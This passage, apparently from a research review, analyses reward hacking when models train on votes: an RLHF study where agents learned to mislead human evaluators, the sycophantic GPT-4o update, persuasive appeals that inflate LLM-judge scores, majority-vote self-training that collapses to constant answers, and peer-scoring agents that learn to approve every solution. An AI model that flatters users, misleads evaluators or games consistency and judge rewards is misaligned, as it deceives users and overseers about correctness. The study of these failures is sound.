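The bottom row is strong evidence that the agent needed the full story to become more accurate. The left-hand column shows that the missing text was not enough by itself to cause hacking, since the hacking disappeared when the researchers changed the model and the prompts. Testing whether the missing text was necessary would have required running the original model and prompts with full stories, which Llama 2's limit made impractical. The researchers also did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts. Each run occupied eight large graphics processors for about three days, and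 they had a small academic budget. They argue that either explanation would make the original finding look fragile, which is reasonable but is a separate claim from the one about missing text.

Chandna and colleagues counted a run as hacked only if the reward rose and accuracy fell. This definition excludes runs in which an agent gained reward while its accuracy stayed near chance. Such runs would still be reward hacking in the broader sense, and they would also fit the original claim that votes had increased while correctness had not.

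In Wen and colleagues' control, an agent trained on the oracle reward became more accurate on QuALITY. If it read the same shortened stories, it must have improved without the rest of the text, perhaps by learning which kinds of answer options tend to be right. In that case, hiding the story from the reward model probably did more damage than hiding it from the agent.

### The reply, and what remains of the finding

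The forum version of the re-examination, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from the original authors. They say the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because they wanted to see what agents learn from flawed supervision, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded an agent to deceive anyone. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real voters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and suggest that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do it.

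The point about time has some merit. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and evaluators in the study had three. But a hurried voter can still look up a quotation or search for a name, whereas these reward models could not check anything. Wen and colleagues had cited earlier debate experiments as a precedent for limiting the judge's information. Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in those experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

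The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which never mentions the missing text. The paper presents its results as the product of standard practice and contrasts them with studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour. In their reply, the authors call the work a "model organism", meaning a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They still maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

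Nobody has repeated the human study, so its results stand for now. After the agent was trained, people with the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers, although the agent had trained only against an automatic reward. This is good evidence that what an agent learns from an imitation of human voters can also work on real people, but poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a careful developer would make sure the agent could read the material and the reward model could check the answer. When Chandna and colleagues did both, the agent earned more reward by being right more often.

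The flaws in the programming result are less serious. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the agent to write dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run the experiment. By design, the reward checked only two easy tests, so the finding applies mainly to developers whose own checks are similarly shallow.

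### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem to which user votes appear to have contributed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

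OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

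Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic evaluations of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

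The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users tend to vote for answers that agree with them, a model trained on their votes will do well in a trial that counts their votes. The testers judged by something closer to OpenAI's intended standard, since its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but they had only impressions to weigh against the trial's numbers.

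This case is more realistic than the QuALITY experiment, but it has no control group. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The company thinks each change may have contributed. It does not report results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

### How rhetoric affects LLM judges

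Many peer-vote rewards now come from LLM judges, which can be swayed by wording that has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with several hundred maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, then scored it again with an irrelevant appeal added, such as a claim that an expert had checked it.

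The researchers report detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations for each type of appeal. Claims of consistency with the judge's past verdicts had the largest effect, raising the average score in 22 combinations, by an average of 3.55% in those cases. Appeals to expert authority raised it in 18, by 2.49%. Flattery raised it in 16, by 1.21%, and appeals to pity raised it in only seven.

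These averages leave out every case in which the score did not rise, so they overstate the typical effect. Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but in their results the average score GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of appeal and problem set. Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six problem sets, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

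The effects are also small in absolute terms, since a 3.55% rise on a score of 3.5 is about 0.12 points. The judges' leniency matters more, because Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, gave these flawed solutions between 3.0 and 3.7 points out of 5 without any appeal. Some of that may be fair credit for sound steps.

A small bias can matter more when the judge chooses between two answers of similar quality. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two sets of solutions to 100 problems, one set won 36% of comparisons, lost 41% and tied 23%. After the researchers added a claim of consistency to that set, it won 42%, lost 40.5% and tied 17.5%. Nearly all the extra wins came from former ties, though the exact figures are uncertain with only 100 problems. An agent competing on rank could gain from such a claim even if judges never preferred a clearly worse answer because of it.

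Appeals were more effective in pairs, and the most effective pair raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the problem set. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some appeals. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the judge often included the persuasive claim in its own reasoning.

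### Plausible explanations

An agent may not need rhetoric to convince a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. The judges saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to lead models into error. The researchers varied only the explanation given with each answer.

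The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when the answers came with no explanation, and 29.7% when they came with a plain justification. They rejected 29.9% when the arguments were written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, so the rhetoric added nothing on average. Other models rated how rhetorical each technique was, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered rejections. However, nobody had optimised any of the text against the judges. Reinforcement learning can find more effective ways of exploiting a judge (see the section on training with an opposing critic).

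Judges also became more willing to accept right answers, wrongly rejecting 12.6% of them with a plain justification and 23.3% without. To see whether explanations made the judges more discerning or merely more generous, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method that separates the two. If CR is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, IR is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

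discernment: d′ = z(CR) − z(IR)

strictness: c = ½ [z(CR) + z(IR)].

Putting the average rates into these formulas gives d′ = 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain one. Strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and also found a clear fall in strictness but no clear change in discernment.

Here, explanations made judges more likely to accept both wrong and right answers. This casts some doubt on the hope, expressed by Leike and colleagues, that explanations make answers easier to judge. A developer could easily miss the change because the additional right answers accepted largely offset the additional wrong ones, and the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

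An agent that trains on such votes has an incentive to justify its wrong answers. Without explanations, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones, so replacing a wrong answer with a right one raised approval by 19.1 points. Adding a plain justification to the wrong answer raised it by 12.7 points, about two-thirds as much, and an agent can do that without being able to solve the problem. Once every answer has a justification, this advantage disappears, and right answers are still accepted more often than wrong ones, by 17.1 points.

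The content of the explanation does matter. Generic text unrelated to the question made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Judges were swayed by reasons that supported the particular answer, whether or not those reasons matched the picture. A judge accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

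Two of the newer judges did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna may not resist explanations in general, since they swayed it on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges about misleading explanations and asking them to solve the problem before reading the answer. Both gave limited protection that varied by judge.

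## Training on a model's own majority answer

Some training methods have the model being trained answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct, without a judge to check the answers for mistakes. Each answer is therefore both a candidate and a vote. Voting adds almost no compute, because reinforcement learning usually draws many samples per question anyway. Training on these votes often raises accuracy at first. However, a model can also earn the reward by making its answers agree, even if they are wrong, and some models have ended up giving the same answer to every question.

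### The algorithm

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on the questions it is about to be tested on, without showing it the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and also applied it to ordinary training sets. Each step of training has four parts:

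1. The model produces N answers to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct.
3. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes the rewarded samples more likely.

The updated model then casts the votes in the next step.

Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and compared each sample's reward with the average reward of the other 31. Suppose 14 samples give the same wrong answer, 11 give the right one and 7 give various others. Each of the 14 scores 1 − 13/31 = 0.58, so the update makes it more likely. Each of the other 18, including the 11 right ones, scores 0 − 14/31 = −0.45 and becomes less likely. If all 32 samples agree, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

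### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 20% of the time, and each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. The wrong answer starts with odds of 0.82 to 1. Its share rises to 62% after one update and 77% after two, while the right answer's share falls from 35% to 24% and then 15%.

After k updates the odds are 0.82 × 2^k to 1, so the leading answer's share approaches 100% whether it is right or wrong. This result assumes that the vote always finds the leading answer and that training on other questions does not affect this one.

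The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to stop the loop. In the idealised solution for RLHF, a penalty with weight β lets the odds of a rewarded answer grow by a factor of up to e^(1/β). Shafayat and colleagues normally set β to 0.001, which would allow a factor of e^1000.

Luck matters mainly at the start. With 32 samples and the shares above, the right answer would win the first vote about 23% of the time, and the update would then favour it. After one update towards the wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning falls below 1%.

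Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling noise from the more serious problem of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer. They analyse the case of two possible answers, where a sample is right with probability ρ. The chance that a vote of m samples differs from the model's underlying majority is then at most

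e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is 0.4, this bound is 53% for 32 samples and 0.6% for 256. The larger vote is more stable, but it is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since each voter is wrong more often than right. Wang and colleagues add that, without outside information, one generally can't tell which questions have a wrong majority, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

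### Why training often helps first

The same loop improves the model on every question where the right answer leads. Suppose the leading answer always starts with 45%, and the right answer starts with 35% when it doesn't lead. The table shows how average accuracy changes if each update doubles the leading answer's odds.

| Updates | Samples that agree with the majority | Accuracy if the right answer leads on 60% of questions | Accuracy if it leads on 30% |
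|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| 1 | 62% | 47% | 36% |
| 2 | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| Limit | 100% | 60% | 30% |

With these numbers, training helps in the long run if the right answer is the most common one on more than 39% of questions. Agreement rises identically whether or not training helps, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell the difference.

In this simple picture, training teaches the model to give directly the answer it would have reached by voting. Results in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) fit this fairly well. On AMC, a set of competition problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 28.6% to 48.9%. A majority vote of 16 samples, without TTRL, scored 49.4%. On 30 harder competition problems from the 2024 AIME, TTRL raised accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8%, while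 voting reached 19.2%.

On MATH-500, an easier set, TTRL scored 73.0% and voting scored 65.0%, so voting accuracy is not a strict ceiling. Wang and colleagues also saw models solve some problems that their initial majority answer had got wrong, and suggest that reasoning learned on one problem may carry over to related ones.

TTRL helps less on hard problems because wrong majorities are much more common there. It raised the same model's accuracy from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest.

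Some of the early gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues print some answers from before training that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, and a model that learns to finish in time will score higher. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the starting model. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, TTRL raised the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 7.7% to 63.2% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues started from the version already trained to follow instructions, which rose from 50.7% to 62.3%. Because the two finished at almost the same level, most of the first model's gain may have been ability that ordinary instruction training would also have brought out.

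### The constant answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to three sets of problems, using each set separately, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy under majority-vote training was roughly double its original accuracy. With two of the sets, it essentially matched the best results from training on true answers.

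On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, accuracy at first rose about as quickly as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then fell. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and in the model's distance from its starting behaviour. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

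The feedback loop on single questions cannot explain this. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had trained on 60% of the set, and by step 1,200 it had trained on each problem only about once. It could not have reinforced the same wrong answer to the same problem many times, so it must have learned something that applied to all problems.

The simplest way for a model to earn this reward is to give the same answer to every problem. If every sampled answer is 1, they all agree and earn the full reward, so no other behaviour can score higher. True accuracy drops to the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward encourages consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so collapse is to be expected once agreeing is easier to learn than solving the problems.

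They suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse, because the model took more than two passes through an easier training set to collapse. This may be because answers to a hard problem scatter widely, so a common guess such as 0 or 1 can win with only a few votes. Each such win makes the guess more common on other problems. Qwen3-14B, a larger model with different pretraining, also collapsed on DAPO.

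Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a different version of the constant answer in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, with 16 samples in each vote. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. They print two answers from step 846, one about the mass of sugar in a solution and the other about a moment of inertia. In both, the model reasons to the correct result (68.4 g for the sugar) but gives 0 as its final answer. Because every sample gave 0, they all earned the full reward.

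The two examples show that the model could still solve at least some problems and had learned not to report the solution, but they don't show that it answered 0 to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already described answering "0" to every maths problem as a way to game a majority vote. The output of the model trained on DAPO was worse, since the text before its final answer was nonsense.

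### How often does training fail?

Wang and colleagues give the broadest comparison, with five small models on six sets of test questions. They trained each model for a fixed time and scored it at the end rather than at its best point, because a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop. They report that plain TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The largest measured loss was on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing would score with ten options.

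The feedback loop is easiest to see in the collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which trained on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Its agreement with its own majority answers rose until it approached 100%, but almost all of those answers were wrong throughout, and its accuracy fell to zero. The run is good evidence that agreement can grow without correctness. Because the model's accuracy was only 0.8% before training, the exam results are better evidence that training can destroy an ability a model had.

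Rahman and colleagues are more pessimistic. Majority-vote training brought lasting improvement only to models already specialised in mathematics, and general Qwen and Llama models failed, in some cases after temporary gains. Part of the disagreement may arise because TTRL studies usually train and score a model on the same questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on one set and tested on others. Gains can transfer to other questions, at least for a maths model. In Liao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AMC rose from 28.6% to 43.2% after it had trained on MATH-500.

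Preparation before reinforcement learning can make up for some of the difference. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a basic Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 maths problems with worked reasoning, and majority-vote training then produced modest gains. The gains were larger when the model had first been trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems without the long reasoning did not work, even after the extra training on mathematical text. The success of majority-vote training seems to depend on how well the model can already reason, which fits the picture above, where such training can only amplify answers the model already tends to give.

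Training on a small test set can also be safer than training on a large training set. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and accuracy stayed high even though the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem. They suggest that the model quickly becomes unanimous on so few problems, and the updates then stop before it can learn to give the same answer to every problem. Wang and colleagues' AIME scores show signs of the same unanimity, since several are multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 3.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%, as one would expect if all 32 samples for each problem gave the same answer. Once a model is this consistent, further training preserves its wrong majority answers as well as its right ones.

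### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

The simplest fix is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to track accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so stopping there kept almost all of the gains. This takes little extra work but requires some true answers. Without any, a developer could watch for the sudden jump in reward, but would miss a model that was slowly settling on wrong answers to individual questions.

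A second fix is to generate all the pseudo-labels with the original model before training starts. A constant answer then earns a reward only on the few problems where it matches the stored label. In Shafayat and colleagues' tests, this made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels. Storing the labels doesn't help with a question like the one in the 45% example, because the stored label is already wrong and training still pushes the model towards it.

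They also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the same level as training on the full set with true answers. The method worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's samples agreed, which requires no true answers. Three passes over a third of the problems is about as much training as one pass over all of them, and the majority-answer run on the full set had collapsed by that point. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

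Wang and colleagues instead keep all the questions but make smaller updates where the vote is close. Their method also stores answers on which the model was once unanimous, and trains on them again if a later vote disagrees. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 cases, though in two of those 24, including the AIME run above, all four methods collapsed. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 45.3%, where plain TTRL had reduced it to 10.9%. The method reduces the sampling noise that a close vote indicates, but it cannot detect a confident majority that is wrong.

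### Looking at the reasoning

CoVo, a method by Zhang and colleagues, also uses the reasoning steps before the final answer. It collects the different final answers that a model's samples gave to a question. After each step of a sample's reasoning, it measures how likely the model would be to give each of those answers next. A sample gets a higher reward if its own final answer is the most likely one from early on and stays so. Zhang and colleagues found that correct solutions tend to have this pattern, while in incorrect ones the most likely answer keeps changing for longer.

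With this reward, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.2% on a set of maths problems, almost the same as the 51.8% it scored after training on true answers. The method should also catch a model that works out 68.4 g and then answers 0, as long as some other sample still answers 68.4 g. If every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare with, and the formula would give them all full marks for consistency. Zhang and colleagues set unanimous questions aside and add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, to keep the samples varied. But the reward is still based entirely on the model's own probabilities, so a mistake the model makes confidently and consistently would earn a high reward.

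### Checking answers with a tool

T³RL, a method from Liao and colleagues, adds evidence from outside the model. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution typically gets five votes instead of one. In the earlier example with 14 wrong samples and 11 right ones, suppose the outputs match for two of the wrong samples and five of the right ones. The wrong answer then has 12 + 10 = 22 votes and the right answer has 6 + 25 = 31, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label.

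T³RL beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models, though some of the differences were small. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is the largest, but that test has the fewest questions, so five percentage points amounts to one and a half problems.

The checking model doesn't need to be good at mathematics. The usual checker scores only 1.7% on AIME problems, but it can write code. When the maths model checked its own solutions with the tool, its AIME accuracy was 16.7%, much closer to its accuracy with plain TTRL. For two other models, self-checking worked almost as well as the separate checker.

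The program follows the solution's own reasoning, so it catches calculation errors better than misunderstandings of the problem. If a solution correctly solves the wrong equation, the program may well confirm it. The tool helped much more on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. On these puzzles, plain TTRL reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. In Liao and colleagues' example, the checker translates the puzzle's statements into formal logic, and a solver then finds who is lying. This tests the answer against the puzzle itself, which may explain why the tool helped more there.

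Tools can add their own errors. The usual checking model judged only 73.2% of the maths model's solutions correctly, and ignoring all unconfirmed solutions worked less well than giving confirmed ones extra votes. With a much weaker checker, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting. Letting the model in training use the tool while it solved problems also lowered accuracy, apparently because mistakes in its code added to mistakes in its reasoning. The main limitation is that the method needs a tool that can check the task, and many tasks where developers use votes have no such tool.

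### Borrowing another model's majority

For those tasks, a developer could take the pseudo-labels from a different model. A constant answer would then earn nothing unless the other model gave it too. This protection is weaker if the two models train on each other's majority answers, because both would earn the full reward by settling on the same constant. The leaderboard results from Kim and colleagues suggest that even a second model that never changes will share some of the first model's errors. On those questions, its vote would reward the wrong answer.

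## Agents that score each other's solutions

In majority-vote training, each sample counts as a vote for the answer it gives, so a right answer that few samples reach usually loses. Agents that read and mark one another's solutions could do better, because an agent may recognise a sound solution that it would not have found itself. CoMAS and SPARTA Alignment, two systems from 2025, train groups of language models on such marks. CoMAS improved accuracy on tests with known answers, but when its designers removed one part of the reward scheme, the agents learned to approve everything.

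### Peer scores before training

The peer marks in *Agents-as-Peers* tracked accuracy, but they also reflected the order of the answers, the marker's severity and the author's visible identity. Some of these biases do more harm than others once marks become rewards. Suppose two equally good answers go to different markers, a lenient one who gives 8 out of 10 and a harsh one who gives 5. Training then favours the first answer. If the developer assigns markers at random, though, this effect mostly averages out over many questions. Shuffling the answers does the same for the effect of order. A preference for a known author doesn't average out, because the same agent gains every time. Hiding names helps, but a judge can still favour answers that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found.

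CoMAS and SPARTA avoid some of these problems. CoMAS picks its judges at random and leaves names out of its prompts. In SPARTA, the same judges score both answers in a comparison, so a harsh judge is harsh to both. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers matters less.

### How CoMAS works

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, started with four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,000 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Each copy has its own parameters, so the four can grow apart during training. The agents discuss each problem for eight rounds, and each round has three steps:

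1. **Solution.** An agent reads the problem and the last two rounds of discussion, then writes a solution.
2. **Evaluation.** An agent lists every error it can find in the solution.
3. **Scoring.** An agent reads the solution and the evaluation, then gives a score, τ, of 1, 2 or 3.

A 3 means that the solution is right and the criticisms are mistaken, a 2 means that it has minor flaws, and a 1 means that the evaluator has found a fatal error. The score then sets two rewards:

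solver: (τ − 1) / 2

evaluator: (3 − τ) / 2.

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the evaluator 0, a score of 1 does the reverse, and a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5. The scorer gets 0 for any valid score and −1 for one in the wrong format, so it gains nothing by being generous or accurate. The system picks the agent for each step at random, so an agent scores its own solution about a quarter of the time.

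The solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, so the two agents cannot both gain from approving every solution. The average reward is therefore always 0.5, whatever the quality of the solutions. Xue and colleagues interpret rewards near 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but the formula would produce that average even if every score were random.

The scores can be very noisy, as in one discussion that Xue and colleagues print in full. The problem asks for the length of a copper wire, and the answer is about 5,000 cm. One solution gets the radius wrong by a factor of ten, arrives at 49.14 cm and rightly scores 1. The next gives 5,000 cm but scores only 2, after the evaluator complains about an unnecessary unit conversion. The last miscalculates the wire's cross-section and gives 4,840 cm. Its evaluator states the correct area but concludes that the wire is 2.38 cm long. The scorer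 dismisses the whole criticism and gives the solution a 3, so this wrong answer earns twice the reward of the right one.

### What the agents gained

Xue and colleagues tested the trained agents on seven benchmarks with known answers or test programs, so the results do not depend on votes. Average accuracy over five repeats of the tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. A rival method that used a true correctness check in training reached 55.4%, and TTRL, which could hold votes only on the maths problems, reached 55.5%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained about 1.5 points from CoMAS. The researchers repeated the tests but not the training, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary between training runs.

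The largest reported gain, 19.8 points, came on school maths problems in AutoGen, a set-up in which several agents work through a problem in conversation. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4%, but the same model had scored 84.0% working alone before any training. Training therefore recovered only part of the accuracy the model lost in AutoGen. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which did not lose accuracy in AutoGen, the corresponding gain was 2.6 points.

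The agents improved, but the scores they learned from contained little information about which solutions were right. Xue and colleagues compared the rewards with the true answers throughout training. At the start, 39.5% of the solutions scored as right were right, while the model's accuracy was 38.4%. Assuming the scored solutions were right as often as the model's accuracy suggests, the scorers passed 20% of right solutions and 19% of wrong ones at the start, and 29% and 24% by step 30.

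Xue and colleagues conclude from these figures that the agents improved because the rewards became more accurate, and that the agents were not hacking the reward. The share of passed solutions that were right rose to 50.1%, but most of that rise would have happened even without better scoring, because the agents were producing more right solutions. The gap between the two pass rates grew early, then stayed at roughly 5 or 6 points. Such a weak signal can still train a model, since random errors tend to cancel over many thousands of scores.

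A single agent that played all three roles gained only 0.1 points when tested alone, while four agents gained 1.5 in the same single round of tests. The difference may have less to do with the number of peers than with the amount of training, because the four-agent system generated 16 times as many samples. Comparing two systems with two agents each is more informative. Two Qwen agents gained 0.3 points, while a Qwen agent paired with a Llama model of similar size gained 2.2. This fits the evidence on shared errors, since a different model is more likely to detect a mistake that a copy would repeat.

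### When evaluators earn rewards for agreeing

Xue and colleagues trained agents under two simpler versions of the scheme to see which parts mattered. In the version without a scorer, several evaluators each judged a solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of evaluators who approved, and evaluators earned rewards by agreeing with each other. The average reward started at about 0.8 and rose steadily towards the maximum of 1.0 as the agents learned to approve every solution.

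The table shows why, for two evaluators who each earn 1 if their verdicts match and 0 if they don't.

| Verdicts | Solver | Each evaluator | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One says each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

The rewards are the same whether the solution is right or wrong. If two honest evaluators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their verdicts match only 58% of the time. Two evaluators who approve everything always agree, and they also give the solver full marks.

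The agents do not have to plan this. Suppose an evaluator finds a real error, but the other evaluator approves 80% of wrong solutions. Reporting the error then earns 0.2 on average, and approving the solution earns 0.8. Training makes both evaluators more likely to approve, so reporting an error earns even less the next time. Honest reporting survives only if evaluators start out good enough that others are likely to report the same errors.

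Evaluators would have earned just as much reward by rejecting everything. The high reward at the start suggests that they were already approving most solutions and that training strengthened this tendency. Solvers were also learning to write solutions that evaluators would approve. Some rewards for agreement can resist this kind of drift (see the section on rewarding voters for informative votes).

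Xue and colleagues print one of the approved solutions, to a problem about the voltage across a copper strip that carries a current in a magnetic field of 0.95 tesla. The solution introduces a made-up quantity called the "Hall charge density", cancels it out and gives an answer of 0.95 volts, which is the strength of the field with a different unit. It never uses the current or the thickness of the strip. The true value is about 16 millionths of a volt, so the answer is about 60,000 times too large. One evaluator repeats the calculation and approves it. The other first reports a calculation error, but then repeats the same steps, gets 0.95 volts again and also approves.

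This version averaged 0.04 points below the untrained model when the agent answered once, and 0.27 points below when the agent took the most common of several answers. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Unanimous approval seems to have kept the agents from learning anything useful without making them much worse.

### When there is no evaluator

The other simplified version removes the evaluator, so agents score solutions without first reading any criticism. This is close to the design in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, where peers' scores directly become the reward. In Xue and colleagues' test, the average reward again began at about 0.8 but then fell as the agents became stricter judges.

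In one example, a chemistry solution uses the right method and gives 0.323 moles of hydrogen, when the exact result is 0.325. The scorer gives it a 1 and criticizes it for an approximation it never made and for ignoring the volume of the container, which cancels out in this problem.

Xue and colleagues had not expected the scores to fall. A plausible explanation is that no reward depends on whether a score is accurate, so nothing keeps the judges' standard from changing. The full version of CoMAS has the same weakness, but its scorers at least have a list of alleged errors to check.

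Accuracy dropped by 0.8 points when measured on single answers and by 0.7 points when measured on the most common of several answers. Nearly all of the single-answer drop came from one programming test, where the agent solved nine fewer of the 164 problems.

Both simplified versions scored below the untrained model, but the comparison with full CoMAS may exaggerate how much the missing parts matter. Xue and colleagues say that their ablations used two agents, yet the CoMAS results they list beside the two variants come from the four-agent system. If the variants had only two agents, the fair comparison is with two-agent CoMAS, which gained only 0.3 points with single answers. The climb in reward towards 1.0 does not depend on this comparison, and it is still good evidence that rewarding evaluators for agreeing can teach them to approve everything.

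### How SPARTA works

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Sparta Alignment*, had models compete in pairs while the others judged. They began with ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on different instruction data. Training ran for eight iterations of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt:

1. The system picks one model at random. In 60% of cases it also picks the opponent at random, and otherwise it chooses from the five models closest in reputation.
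2. Both models answer the prompt.
3. The other eight models score each answer out of 10.
4. The system averages the scores, and the answer with the higher average wins.
5. The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls.

At the end of each iteration, all ten models train on every pair of winning and losing answers, using a method that learns from pairwise votes without a separate reward model.

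The average in step 4 gives more weight to judges with higher reputations. If judge k has reputation R_k and gives a score of s_k, the answer's overall score is

s̄ = Σ R_k s_k / Σ R_k.

After a duel between models i and j, the reputation of model i changes by

(s̄_i − s̄_j) × tanh(σ_i) × max(|Φ(z_i) − Φ(z_j)|, ε).

The first factor is the margin of victory. In the second, σ_i measures how much the model's reputation has changed recently, and tanh turns it into a number between 0 and 1, so settled reputations move more slowly. In the third, z_i is the model's lead in reputation divided by a measure of how unstable the two reputations are, and z_j is the same number with the opposite sign. Φ converts each into a probability on the normal curve, and ε is a small minimum. If σ is 1 for both models, their reputations differ by 1.41, and the winner's margin is 2 points, the winner gains 2 × 0.76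 × 0.68, or about 1.04.

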